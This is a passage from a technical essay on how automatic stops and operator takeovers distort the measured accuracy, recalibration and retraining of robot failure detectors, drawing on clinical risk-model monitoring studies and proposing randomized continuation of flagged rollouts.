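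An earlier version of the work, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), includes a case close to an automatic stop, in which clinicians treat nearly everyone whose predicted risk is above 50% and almost nobody below it. This greatly slowed detection when the change was concentrated among high-risk patients, but hardly at all when low-risk patients changed too.

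If a robot stops at every alarm, the method would let engineers notice when unflagged rollouts fail more often, but not when the alarms become less accurate. The absence of a warning from the method is therefore weak evidence that the detector still works.

In their 2024 paper, Feng and colleagues also test the method on the records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea after an operation. The monitor signalled a problem in late 2020, and they list several possible causes, including the pandemic and a change in how the department gave anti-nausea drugs. They had to assume conditional exchangeability, meaning that treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics would have had the same risk of nausea without treatment. The test can't confirm that the signal was right, because there is no record of how the treated patients would have fared without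 treatment.

### How a useful warning can look useless

In *The early warning paradox*, Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) used records from King's College Hospital in London to compare how well age and haemoglobin level, which can fall because of a haemorrhage, predicted death within 24 hours. Haemoglobin did no better than chance, and age did far better. Ellis and colleagues ask whether a clinician called to an anaemic patient should see the oldest patient on the ward instead.

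Their explanation is that doctors can treat a haemorrhage but not old age. When a low haemoglobin level leads to a transfusion that saves the patient, the records show a low level followed by survival. If a warning sign always led to successful treatment, it would never come before a death, and it would look worthless or even reassuring. The same thing happens to a detector's warnings when an engineer counts takeovers as successes.

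The experiment illustrates the paradox but is only weak evidence for it, because haemoglobin might be a poor predictor of death within a day even if nobody treated anaemia. Ellis and colleagues argue that adding transfusion records wouldn't resolve this, because the reasons for giving a transfusion are related to the risk of death.

The paradox also requires that the treatment works. Ellis and colleagues cite two randomized trials of pop-up alerts for acute kidney injury, which changed what clinicians did but didn't improve patients' outcomes. In one of them, mortality at non-teaching hospitals was 15.6% with the alerts and 8.6% without. If a treatment has no effect, outcomes are the same with or without it, so the records fairly reflect the warning's accuracy.

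For robots, the paradox should be strongest for alarms that a person can easily act on. Suppose a wobbling grip and a jammed drawer would each end in failure 70% of the time if no one intervened. An operator can steady the grip in a second but can't free the drawer. In the log, wobbles are mostly followed by success and jams by failure, so an engineer comparing them would conclude that only the jam predicts failure.

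The same bias can make engineers choose the wrong detector. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, worked out its size for a randomized trial in which the analyst calculates the AUC separately for treated and untreated patients and averages the two. The expected result for a model $f$ is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha + \beta\,\sigma(f),$$

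where $\theta(f)$ is the true AUC without treatment. The numbers $\alpha$ (below 1) and $\beta$ (above 0) depend on the trial and are the same for every model. The last term, $\sigma(f)$, is the covariance between the model's ranking of patients and the effect of treatment on each patient's chance of falling ill. A helpful treatment lowers that chance, so its effect is negative. A model that gives its highest scores to the patients who benefit most therefore has a negative $\sigma(f)$ and loses points for it. If two models have the same $\sigma$, the better one still comes out ahead on average. Otherwise the worse one can win, and the winner may be the model that is poorer at finding the people whom treatment would help.

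In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) point out that when clinicians treat the patients whom a program flags, the program's precision looks too low and its predictions of safety look too accurate. In their simulations, the apparent precision fell substantially as soon as the program went into use. Of the monitoring methods they compared, a naive one was therefore the quickest to signal when the program really deteriorated for all patients, but it was among the slowest in other situations. A robotics team that compares a detector's test results with its first month of deployment can expect a similar drop if its log counts takeovers as successes.

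### Where robots differ from patients

Clinicians don't act on every warning, so some flagged patients go untreated and show what happens without treatment. A robot that stops automatically provides no such cases. Some hospitals have the same problem because they use a fixed rule to decide who gets help. Chen and colleagues mention the LACE index, which scores a patient's risk of soon returning to hospital. A hospital might arrange follow-up only for patients who score above 10. Chen and colleagues note that inverse-propensity weighting can't be used under such a rule, because it needs some randomness in who gets help.

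Automatic stops also have the advantage of depending only on the logged score, so conditional exchangeability holds for the alarms. It can still fail when operators stop the robot on their own initiative.

When a fixed rule decides who is treated, some researchers compare people just above and just below the threshold, who should be nearly alike. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) builds on this method, known as regression discontinuity. It assumes that outcomes would otherwise change smoothly with risk, so any sudden jump at the threshold is due to the treatment. An engineer might try to use the same assumption to estimate how often rollouts just above the threshold would have failed, based on those just below it.

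That works if the detector checks the robot once, at a fixed moment such as just before a grasp. Most detectors check the score continuously, which makes the two groups differ. In a completed rollout with a peak score of 0.59, the score came close to the threshold of 0.6 and then fell, often because the robot recovered. In a rollout stopped at 0.6, the score was still rising. Judging the alarms by the near misses would therefore probably make them look less accurate than they are. A patient's score at discharge doesn't have this problem, since the hospital calculates it once.

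Hospitals also record whether the patient recovered or died after treatment, and when a treatment only partly works, the outcome gives some evidence of how serious the condition was. A halted robot leaves no comparable evidence. A skilled operator who takes over can finish almost any simple task, so the operator's success doesn't show whether the robot was failing.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

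*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* allows assumptions that fall between assuming nothing about stopped rollouts and assuming they are just like completed ones. The analyst states how much stopped rollouts might differ from completed ones with the same recorded information. For instance, stopped rollouts might have failed at between one and two times the observed rate if they had continued.

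This requires some flagged rollouts that ran to the end. Suppose operators overrode 25 of the 125 alarms because the robot looked fine, and 10 of those rollouts (40%) failed. The other 100 rollouts stopped. Operators presumably let the safer-looking ones continue, so the stopped rollouts would probably have failed at least 40% of the time, and the engineer might allow for up to 80%. Then between 50 and 90 of the 125 alarms were correct, which puts recall between 71% and 82%, precision between 40% and 72%, and the false-alarm rate between 3.9% and 8.1%.

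The upper multiple of two is a judgement that can't be checked from the log, and engineers could reasonably choose other numbers. For comparisons between groups of loan applicants, the paper also reports how strong the unseen differences would have to be to overturn a conclusion. A report on the robot could similarly state that precision is above 50% only if stopped rollouts fail more than 1.3 times as often as overridden ones, so that readers can decide whether that is likely. Letting a randomly chosen share of flagged rollouts continue would narrow the range without anyone having to choose a multiple.

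Differences between decision-makers, such as lenient and strict judges, can help too. Two warehouses that use the same robots with different thresholds allow a similar comparison, provided their work is alike. Suppose the first warehouse has the log in the running example. The second has a higher threshold, and in 1,000 rollouts it records 60 stops, 50 failures and 890 successes. In the second warehouse, the 65 rollouts with peak scores between the two thresholds ran to the end, and 30 of them failed. Only the outcomes of the 60 stopped rollouts remain unknown. At the lower threshold, recall must then be between 60% and 82%, and precision between 24% and 72%, apart from sampling error.

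Comparing two detectors can be easier than measuring the accuracy of either one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* studies whether an institution can replace its current algorithm with a better one when many outcomes are missing. The method fills in every missing outcome in the current algorithm's favour. If the replacement still makes fewer errors, it is better whatever the missing outcomes were. For robots, this means counting every stop as a correct alarm, which is the right rule for this comparison even though it gives a misleading precision.

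Suppose a new detector, tested on the stored rollouts, flags 10 of the 20 failures that the current one missed, 4 of the 855 successes, and all but 5 of the 125 stopped rollouts. It avoids 10 known errors and adds 4. In the worst case, all 5 of the stopped rollouts it didn't flag would have failed, which adds 5 more errors, and it still makes 1 fewer error than the current detector. If all 5 would have succeeded, it makes 11 fewer. Engineers can test the new detector on a stopped rollout only up to the moment of the stop, so if it hasn't raised an alarm by then, they should count it as not flagging that rollout.

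The paper's theorem assumes that every kind of case sometimes has a visible outcome, so it doesn't formally cover a robot that always stops when flagged. The counting argument still holds for the rollouts in the log, but it can rarely show that a detector with fewer alarms than the current one is better. If the new detector in the example had been silent on 6 of the stopped rollouts instead of 5, the log would not have been enough to prove that it was better.

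## What happens when the detector is recalibrated or retrained on what the stops leave behind

Conditions change after a robot is deployed, so engineers have good reason to reset the detector's threshold periodically. In the towel-folding tests described earlier, thresholds worked better when the calibration successes came from the changed scene. A deployment log collects recent successes with no extra work, but if every alarm stops the robot, the only successes the robot completes alone are those the old threshold let through. Recalibrating on the log then moves the threshold down or up, depending on how the log counts the stops.

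### Leaving out the stops lowers the threshold

Suppose the threshold starts at the 95% quantile of the peak scores of successful rollouts, so 5% of would-be successes set off an alarm and are stopped, and the other 95% run to the end. An engineer later recalibrates the threshold in the same way on the latest completed successes, with $\alpha$ still at 5%. The new threshold flags the top 5% of the completed successes, which is 4.75% of all would-be successes. It also flags the 5% that the old threshold already stopped, so the false-alarm rate rises to 9.75%.

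If $F_k$ is the false-alarm rate after $k$ recalibrations, only a share $1-F_k$ of would-be successes reach the log, and the next threshold lets through $1-\alpha$ of those. Therefore

$$1-F_{k+1} = (1-\alpha)(1-F_k), \quad\text{which gives}\quad F_k = 1-(1-\alpha)^{k+1}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, the false-alarm rate is 9.75% after one recalibration, 26.5% after five and 43% after ten. In the running example of 1,000 rollouts, ten recalibrations raise the number of false alarms from 45 to 388. The lower threshold also catches more real failures, but even if it caught all 100 of them, only about one alarm in five would be correct.

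The completed rollouts don't reveal the problem, because at every recalibration 5% of the available successes lie above the new threshold, as the engineer intended. The engineer does see the robot stop more often, at least 468 times per 1,000 rollouts after ten recalibrations instead of 125, but could easily blame the policy, which hasn't changed.

The formula assumes large samples, continuous scores, a stop at every alarm, and a policy and workplace that stay the same. Small samples change only the speed of the drift. The new threshold still can't be higher than the old one, because no completed success had a peak score above it. With 50 successes per recalibration, the corrected quantile flags 2/51 of the remaining successes each time instead of 5%, so the false-alarm rate after ten rounds averages $1-(49/51)^{11}$, or 36%. Coarse scores, such as whole numbers, can halt the drift, because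 the threshold stays the same if more than 5% of the completed successes share the highest score that doesn't set off an alarm. The drift also levels off if some flagged rollouts are allowed to continue, since their high scores then enter the log.

A change in the workplace makes the problem worse. Suppose a new towel makes the robot jerkier and pushes half of its successes over the threshold. The engineer should raise the threshold, but the log contains only the smoother half of the successes, and recalibrating on them raises the false-alarm rate from 50% to 52.5%. If every success scored above the threshold, the log would contain no successes to recalibrate on.

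Engineers can slow the drift by pooling the new successes with the original calibration set, which they collected without stops. Each recalibration sets the threshold so that a fraction $\alpha$ of the pool, here 5%, scores above it. None of the recent successes scores above the current threshold, so the threshold stops falling only when the original successes make up that whole 5%. If the original set always forms a share $w$ of the pool, the false-alarm rate settles at $\alpha/w$, which is 10% if the original set is half the pool and 50% if it is a tenth. If $w$ is no larger than $\alpha$, the drift continues until the detector flags nearly everything.

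| Recalibrations | Latest successes only | Half original, half latest | All successes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 26.5% | 9.8% | 11.9% |
| 10 | 43.1% | 10.0% | 14.5% |

The last column assumes that each round adds as many new successes as the original set contained and that the engineer keeps them all. The drift there is slow but never ends, because the original set becomes a smaller share of the pool each round. Keeping a large share of original data steadies the threshold, but partly because those rollouts come from the old conditions and don't reflect the changes that prompted the recalibration.

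### Counting rescues as successes raises the threshold

Suppose a person takes over at every alarm and finishes the job, and the log records a success each time. Recalibration then uses 980 scores, 125 from the rescued rollouts and 855 from those the robot completed alone, and allows 5% of them, or 49, to exceed the new threshold. The rescued rollouts have the highest scores in the log, so the new threshold falls among them, and alarms drop from 125 to 49.

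If failures and successes are evenly mixed among the flagged scores, about 31 of the 49 remaining alarms (64%) are correct. Recall falls from 80% to 31%, and the detector misses 69 failures per 1,000 rollouts instead of 20. Recall would be 49% if the real failures had all the highest scores, and 4% if the false alarms did. In the evenly mixed case, the false-alarm rate falls to 2%, well below the detector's 5% target.

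This calculation treats a rollout's score at the stop as its peak. If scores climb gradually, most recorded scores will be just above the old threshold, and some rollouts that the new threshold lets continue will cross it a moment later. Each recalibration then raises the threshold less and removes fewer alarms.

The upward drift soon settles, unlike the downward one. The recipe keeps the total number of alarms, true and false, at 5% of the logged successes. In 1,000 rollouts, the logged successes are the 900 that would have succeeded anyway plus the failures that operators rescued, so the limit is about 46 alarms. If the policy got worse and failed half the time, the limit would drop to at most 26 alarms while failures rose to 500, a recall of about 5%.

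In a real log, some stops end in a successful takeover and others in a halt that is counted as a failure or not counted at all. In the running example, the threshold falls if fewer than 45 of the 125 stops are logged as successes and rises if more than 45 are. So whether the threshold rises or falls depends on how often operators complete the task, which is a poor measure of how often the alarms were right.

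### Adjusting the threshold after every success

Some systems adjust the threshold after each rollout instead of in batches. Let $M$ be the peak score of a successful rollout and $\tau$ the threshold. After each success, the rule is

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[M > \tau] - \alpha\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size and $\mathbf{1}[M>\tau]$ is 1 if the rollout set off an alarm and 0 if it didn't. Failures leave the threshold alone, because an alarm can only be false on a rollout that succeeds. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, use this rule with $\eta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ on scores between 0 and 1, in tests where alarms never stop the robot. Each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each quiet success lowers it by 0.005, so the movements cancel out when one success in ten sets off an alarm.

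The rule works even if conditions keep changing. After $N$ successes, the observed false-alarm rate is within $(1+\eta)/(\eta N)$ of $\alpha$, whatever the order of the rollouts and however the score changes. With these settings the margin is $21/N$, or about 2 percentage points after 1,000 successes. The bound holds because scores stay between 0 and 1, which limits how far the threshold can move in one direction.

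If every alarm stops the robot, no false alarm is ever recorded, so the threshold only falls, by 0.005 per observed success. A threshold that starts at 0.7 reaches 0.5 after 40 successes and 0 after 140, when almost any movement sets off an alarm. The bound still holds, but it is no longer reassuring. The observed false-alarm rate is always 0, which is 0.1 below the target, so the bound requires $21/N \ge 0.1$. The robot can therefore finish at most 210 jobs on its own before the detector blocks all the rest.

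When rescues count as successes, every alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, even when the alarm is correct. A comparison by Jadhav and colleagues suggests how much this can reduce detection. In one set of simulated tasks, they updated the threshold after every rollout instead of only after successes, so catching a failure also raised it. The false-alarm rate fell from 8.2% to 0.5%, but the share of failures flagged fell from 94% to 29%.

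The rule adapts online conformal prediction, in which a program usually outputs a set of possible answers meant to include the right one with a stated probability. As *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) describes it, the threshold rises by $\eta(1-\alpha)$ when the set misses the right answer and falls by $\eta\alpha$ when it doesn't. Most such methods assume that the right answer becomes known at every step, according to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026). Among the few exceptions, *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2024) studies the case closest to a robot's stop, in which the right answer is revealed only if the set contained it. The program can still detect a miss, which is enough to determine that the threshold should rise. The robot's equivalent of a miss is a false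 alarm, but a stop hides whether one has occurred, so these methods can't be carried over directly to a detector that stops the robot at every alarm.

### Failure recordings that end early

Recalibration changes only the detector's threshold, while retraining changes the score. Retraining a detector that learns from both successes and failures requires recordings of robots failing, and stops make those recordings rarer and shorter.

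Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, encountered this problem on a real arm. Their detector learns from the policy's internal activations to distinguish frames of successful attempts from frames recorded after a failure has begun. They date the start of a failure to when an object is dropped or, if earlier, to the time by which 90% of successful attempts had reached a stage that the failed attempt never reached. In simulation, failed attempts ran to the time limit, and 64% to 66% of their frames came after the failure began. On the real robot, an operator stopped failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of their frames did.

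The detector did much worse on the robot. In simulation, with the OpenVLA policy, its AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00 on three groups of tasks. On the robot, it was 0.70 for a task with a pot, a lid and a stove, and 0.60 for stacking cups. The 95% intervals, 0.44 to 0.95 and 0.33 to 0.86, both include 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing. A comparison detector that used all of the activations had the same problem.

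The robot data were also scarce, with 11 failures and 8 successes on the stove task and 14 failures and 8 successes on the cups. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether that was the cause by retraining the simulated detector on random subsets of the same size. Its median AUC was still between 0.86 and 1.00. They also retrained the robot detector on 6, 10 or 14 attempts and found that more attempts didn't help. They conclude that the length of the recorded failures is the problem.

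These checks make the small number of attempts an unlikely explanation, but they don't isolate the effect of length, because the robot ran a different policy on different tasks with real cameras. A cleaner test would cut the simulated failures off two seconds after they began and retrain on the shortened recordings. Another of their experiments, with a third policy, came close to this by scoring only the opening frames of each simulated attempt. In a pot-lifting task, 58 of 91 failures happened after those frames, and the AUC was 0.58. In a bell-pressing task, where a failing arm never reached the bell and the problem was visible early, the AUC was 0.72. How much a shorter recording hurts detection evidently depends on when the failure becomes visible.

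Short recordings still contain useful information. The best of several versions of the robot detector caught 8 of the 11 stove failures, typically two seconds before the operator stepped in, with one false alarm in 8 successes. On the cup task, the best version caught all six attempts that failed on the second cup but none of the four that failed on the first. Those four ended before the robot reached any state the detector had learned to recognize. Choosing the best version after seeing the results makes the detector look more accurate than it is.

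The operator in this study waited for something to go wrong, so the recordings contained at least the start of each failure. An automatic stop at an early alarm would leave no frames of the failure. In the running example, only the 20 failures that the detector missed would be recorded in full. A new detector trained on those recordings might catch failures like those 20 but miss ones like the other 80, unless the engineers kept the failures from the original training data.

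Detectors trained only on successes have a related problem. If engineers retrain a novelty score such as FAIL-Detect's on completed deployment successes, they leave out the unusual rollouts that would have succeeded had the old detector not stopped them. Rollouts like those will then get even higher novelty scores, which adds to the downward drift of the threshold.

### Retraining on labels that the stops have changed

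Labelling every stopped rollout as a failure gives engineers more failures to train on, but it also trains the new detector to repeat the old one's false alarms. In the running example, this labelling gives 145 failures, of which 45, or 31%, are rollouts that would have succeeded.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, simulated the same mechanism in a hospital. Their model predicts whether a patient in intensive care will die within 48 hours. In the simulation, when the model wrongly predicts death, doctors switch the patient to palliative care and the patient dies, so the wrong prediction becomes the recorded outcome. The researchers trained the model on older records, updated it on each later year's data, and measured it against the true outcomes. The model got worse over the years, though it could seem stable or better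 when judged by the corrupted records. Methods for learning from noisy labels didn't solve the problem, because the label errors fell on the patients the model already got wrong rather than at random.

The initial false-alarm rate mattered a great deal. The threshold with the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, had a false-alarm rate of 19%. A threshold with a 9% rate started with a slightly lower F1 score but gave a better model in the long run. A model with a 20% false-alarm rate whose errors were corrected half the time, at random, held up better than a model with a 10% rate and no corrections, although both began by corrupting about the same number of labels. Adam and colleagues explain that raising the threshold removes only the errors just above the old one, while random corrections also fix the model's most confident mistakes. For a robot, this suggests that learning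 how a random share of flagged rollouts would have ended may help more than having fewer alarms.

Their simulation assumes the worst case, in which every false alarm corrupts a label. Doctors would often ignore a wrong prediction, but the assumption holds exactly for a robot that stops at every alarm and has a log that counts every stop as a failure. They also point out that a silent trial, in which a model runs without anyone seeing its predictions, can't reveal the problem. Running a robot detector silently before deployment would likewise give a sound first calibration but wouldn't show what later updates will do.

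Labelling rescues as successes corrupts the data in the opposite direction. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied this for CHARTwatch, a system that has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. They used surveys and chart reviews of 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented a bad outcome, then simulated retraining at several such rates. In the simulation closest to the real system, which assumed that alerts saved 10% of the patients concerned, each retraining lowered AUC by less than 2 points, but the losses accumulated. Removing patients who had an alert but no bad outcome from the retraining data appeared to help.

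The small loss is weak reassurance for a robot team, because an operator who takes over a simple task can rescue nearly every failing rollout rather than one in ten, and far more labels would then be wrong. Removing the rescued rollouts from the training data avoids the false labels but also removes most of the failures that the detector caught.

Repeated retraining on rescued outcomes can also make a detector's predictions swing back and forth. In the earlier example, a wobbling grip leads to failure 70% of the time when nobody helps. If the detector learns this and the robot stops at every wobble, a person rescues all of those rollouts, and the log shows no failures after a wobble. A detector retrained on this log raises no alarms for wobbles, so 70% of the rollouts with a wobble fail, and the next version, trained on those failures, raises alarms again.

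The predictions can also settle on a wrong number. Suppose 70% of wobbling rollouts would fail without help, the detector only displays its estimate, and operators step in with a probability equal to that estimate. At an estimate of 70%, they rescue 70% of these rollouts, and 70% of the remaining 30% fail, so the log shows a failure rate of 21%. After retraining on that log, the detector displays 21%, operators step in less, and the next log shows 55%. With repeated retraining, the estimate converges on 41%, where 59% of the rollouts get no help and 70% of those fail. The estimate then matches the log, but it is well below the 70% risk that operators need to know. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses both patterns in a general model of repeated refitting, in which a score either ends up predicting its own effect or alternates between two values.

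One model's interventions can also spoil the data for another. *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Mount Sinai's summary of a hospital simulation study, warns that any naively deployed model can "disrupt the function of current and future models". This could happen with Sentinel, which has two detectors. When one detector stops the robot, engineers also lose the outcome they would need to check or retrain the other.

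### What theory proves about repeated retraining

The general theory of models that change their own data is called performative prediction. Its basic procedure is to train a model, deploy it, collect the resulting data, and retrain. If the data change only slightly when the model changes, and the training objective is mathematically well behaved, the procedure converges to a stable model, one that best fits the data its own use produces. This result assumes that every outcome is observed.

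Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) drop that assumption in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. In their setting, a lender sees whether a loan is repaid only if the applicant's score reaches a fixed threshold. They prove that retraining on the visible cases alone can produce a model as far from the one the full data would give as the range of possible models allows, even if the model has no effect on the data.

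Their proof uses a small example in which every applicant would repay, but 90% are of type A and 10% of type B. The model has one parameter, $\theta \geq 0$, and scores type B as $\theta$ and type A as $-\theta$. The lender accepts anyone with a score of at least 0. With full data, the best fit is $\theta = 0$, which accepts everyone. But if the lender starts with any $\theta$ above 0, it accepts only type B. All of them repay, so retraining pushes $\theta$ to its maximum and keeps it there. The lender goes on rejecting nine applicants in ten, and no later data can correct the mistake. The robot equivalent would be a detector that stops every rollout of some harmless kind and becomes more confident about the rest each time engineers retrain it. The example is a worst case, so it doesn't show how bad the problem usually is.

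Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious procedure. For each unseen outcome, the analyst states a range that contains its probability, and the training objective assumes roughly the worst case within that range. The retrained models then end up within a distance of

$$\frac{\kappa}{1-c}$$

from the stable model that full data would give. The number $c$, which must be below 1, measures how strongly each round of retraining responds to the previous model. The number $\kappa$ is the largest error that the missing outcomes can cause in one round. For a standard logistic regression, the limit on $\kappa$ is proportional to the share of cases with no outcome multiplied by the average width of their ranges. If a robot stops on 12.5% of rollouts and the engineer knows nothing about them, that product is 0.125. If the engineer can say that each stopped rollout had between a 40% and an 80%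 chance of failing, it falls to 0.05. The theorem doesn't prove that the models converge, only that they stay within this distance in the long run.

In a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, where credit scores changed in response to the lender's decisions, the procedure came close to the results of a lender that could see every outcome. Training only on accepted applicants gave results farther from that benchmark, and reusing data from earlier rounds hardly helped. A method that combines outcome predictions with weights for the chance of acceptance did worst and diverged, possibly because a fixed threshold gives rejected applicants no chance of acceptance.

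The procedure narrows the ranges by assuming a limit on how much the chance of repayment can differ between similar applicants. In the main experiments, Valdrighi and colleagues supplied the correct limit. In practice an analyst would have to estimate it, and the researchers note that this can't be done with data from accepted applicants alone when acceptance follows a fixed threshold. In a further experiment, they estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

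*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* addresses the case where people, such as borrowers, change their behavior in response to a model. An object such as a towel doesn't respond to a failure detector, so for robots the missing outcomes are probably a larger problem than responses to the model. An exception is when engineers also retrain the policy on operators' corrections, because the detector then influences which corrections the policy learns from and how it fails later.

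*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) considers the simpler case of an unchanging population. It shows that a decision-maker who only ever uses deterministic rules may never reach the best rule, even though that rule is itself deterministic. Using rules with some randomness during learning avoids this, because they accept a few cases that the current model would reject. For a failure detector, that means letting some flagged rollouts continue. This would also supply the high-scoring successes that recalibration lacks, and engineers could weight them to stand in for the ones the robot never finished.

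## Letting some flagged robots continue at random

The most direct way to recover the missing outcomes is to let a few randomly chosen flagged rollouts run to the end. At a rollout's first alarm, the robot's software draws a random number that gives the robot a known probability $e$, the continuation probability, of carrying on as if no alarm had sounded. Otherwise the robot stops as usual. The software logs the score, the value of $e$ and the result of the draw. This procedure, called randomized continuation, gives every flagged rollout some chance of finishing.

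### Weighting the rollouts that run on

In the running example, 125 of 1,000 rollouts set off an alarm, and 80 of those 125 would fail if allowed to continue. With $e = 0.2$, about 25 of the 125 flagged rollouts continue. The draw doesn't depend on anything about the rollout, so these 25 should be typical of all 125, with about 16 failing and 9 succeeding. Each represents five flagged rollouts, so an engineer multiplies both counts by 5 and gets 80 true alarms and 45 false ones. Rollouts without an alarm always finish, so each counts once. The estimated recall is then 80 of 100, the false-alarm rate is 45 of 900, and precision is 80 of 125, all of which match the true values.

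Leaving out the weights distorts recall and the false-alarm rate but not precision. The raw counts are 16 caught failures and 20 missed ones, which gives a recall of 44%, and 9 false alarms among 864 successes, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. Precision is still 64%, because every flagged rollout has the same weight.

The software should draw only once per rollout. If it drew again at every step while the score stayed above the threshold, a rollout whose alarm lasted ten steps would have about one chance in ten million of continuing. Nearly all the completed rollouts would have brief alarms, and those probably succeed more often. Manapat (2018), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, gives similar advice about card payments at Stripe. A fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, so the system should let the whole payment session through or block all of it.

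### What an accurate estimate costs

With 25 continued alarms, the standard error of the precision estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{25}} \approx 0.10,$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 83%. That is wide, but the log without any continued alarms allowed everything from 0 to 100%.

To get this standard error, the engineer has to divide the weighted failures by the weighted number of continued alarms:

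$$\text{estimated precision} = \frac{\sum_i \xi_i Y_i / e_i}{\sum_i \xi_i / e_i}.$$

Here $\xi_i$ is 1 if flagged rollout $i$ continued and 0 if it was stopped, and $Y_i$ is 1 if the rollout fails when left to run. Dividing by the actual 125 alarms instead gives a larger standard error, 0.15. If 30 rollouts happen to continue instead of 25, the weighted count of failures rises by about a fifth even though the alarms are no better. The denominator in the formula above also rises by a fifth, which offsets this increase.

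For a margin of 5 points either way at 95% confidence, the engineer needs

$$0.64 \times 0.36 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 354$$

continued alarms. About 227 of those rollouts will fail, and a stop might have prevented each of those failures. At $e = 0.2$, it takes about 14,000 rollouts to produce 354 continued alarms. The detector would miss about 280 failures over the same period anyway, so the experiment raises the number of completed failures by roughly 80%. Halving the margin would quadruple all these numbers.

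This margin requires 227 failures whatever the value of $e$. A smaller $e$ only spreads them over more rollouts, from 2,800 at $e = 1$ to about 57,000 at $e = 0.05$. If the workplace changes often, a slow estimate is poor because it averages over conditions that no longer exist.

Recall takes fewer continued alarms to estimate than the false-alarm rate does. With 25 continued alarms, the estimated number of true alarms is 80, give or take 12, and an error of 12 moves recall only to 77% or 82%. Chance variation in the 20 misses affects the recall estimate more. The same error of 12 moves the false-alarm rate to 3.7% or 6.3%, so 25 continued alarms are too few to tell whether a detector meets a 5% target.

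A good guess about each alarm can reduce the cost. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, study a similar trade-off, in which a cheap automated rater scores every answer from an AI model and an expensive rater, such as a person, scores only some. Applied to the robot, their estimator of the number of true alarms is

$$\sum_i \left[ g_i + \frac{\xi_i}{e_i}\,(Y_i - g_i) \right],$$

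where $g_i$ is a guess, made at the alarm, of the chance that rollout $i$ will fail. A stopped rollout contributes only the guess. A continued one also contributes a weighted correction, and because chance picks the continued ones, the corrections cancel any bias in the guesses on average. A constant guess of 0.64 gives the same standard error as before, about 0.10. If a better guess halved the squared error, the standard error would fall to 0.074, and the engineer could reach the same margin with 40% fewer failures.

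### Spending a damage budget

Some failures cost a few seconds and others break a glass. Suppose rollout $i$ fails with probability $q_i$ and does damage $D_i$ when it fails. The expected damage from continuing is $\sum_i e_i q_i D_i$. Each rollout that would fail adds $1/e_i$ to the weighted count of true alarms with probability $e_i$ and adds nothing otherwise, so the variance of the count is $\sum_i q_i (1/e_i - 1)$. To minimize the variance for a fixed amount of damage, add the damage with a multiplier $\lambda$ and set the derivative for each $e_i$ to zero:

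$$-\frac{q_i}{e_i^2} + \lambda q_i D_i = 0, \quad\text{which gives}\quad e_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda D_i}}.$$

The probability of letting a flagged robot continue should be inversely proportional to the square root of the damage its failure would cause, capped at 1, and the budget determines $\lambda$. The robot's chance of failure doesn't affect this probability because it raises the expected damage and the variance in the same proportion.

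Suppose that 100 of the 125 alarms involve foam blocks and 25 involve glasses, that 64% of the runs in each group would fail if the robot continued, and that a broken glass does 16 times as much damage as a dropped block.

| Rule | $e$ for blocks | $e$ for glasses | Expected damage | Standard error of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same $e$ for all | 0.2 | 0.2 | 64 | 18 |
| One over the square root of $D$ | 0.5 | 0.125 | 64 | 13 |
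| One over $D$ | 0.8 | 0.05 | 64 | 18 |

Making $e$ fall in direct proportion to the damage is too cautious. It is more accurate on the blocks but less accurate on the glasses, where very few rollouts continue and each has a weight of 20. Overall, it does no better than ignoring the damage.

The same square root appears in related problems. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) uses this kind of derivation to choose which test examples to label when all labels cost the same. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), the best probability of using a data point is proportional to its influence divided by the square root of its cost. In a simulation with 3,000 points and costs between 1 and 1,000, that rule reached a given error at the lowest total cost. A rule that ignored cost needed fewer steps.

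If the engineer uses the estimator with accurate guesses, the best $e$ becomes proportional to $\sqrt{(1-q)/D}$. A rollout with a 90% chance of failing should continue a little less than half as often as one with a 50% chance and the same damage at stake. The outcome of the 90% rollout is easier to predict, so the engineer learns less from seeing it.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) shows that the variance can become very large when the sampling probability is small in places where the guess is badly wrong. If a flagged rollout continues with $e = 0.01$ and fails, it adds 100 to an estimate that should be 80. Setting a minimum value for $e$ prevents this.

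For some alarms, letting the robot continue is never acceptable, so $e$ must be 0 and the estimate covers only the remaining alarms. If the robot always stops when a glass is at stake, the engineer can estimate that 64 of the 100 block alarms are true, but overall precision could be anywhere from 51% to 71%, depending on how many of the 25 glass alarms are true.

### Fraud detection and lending

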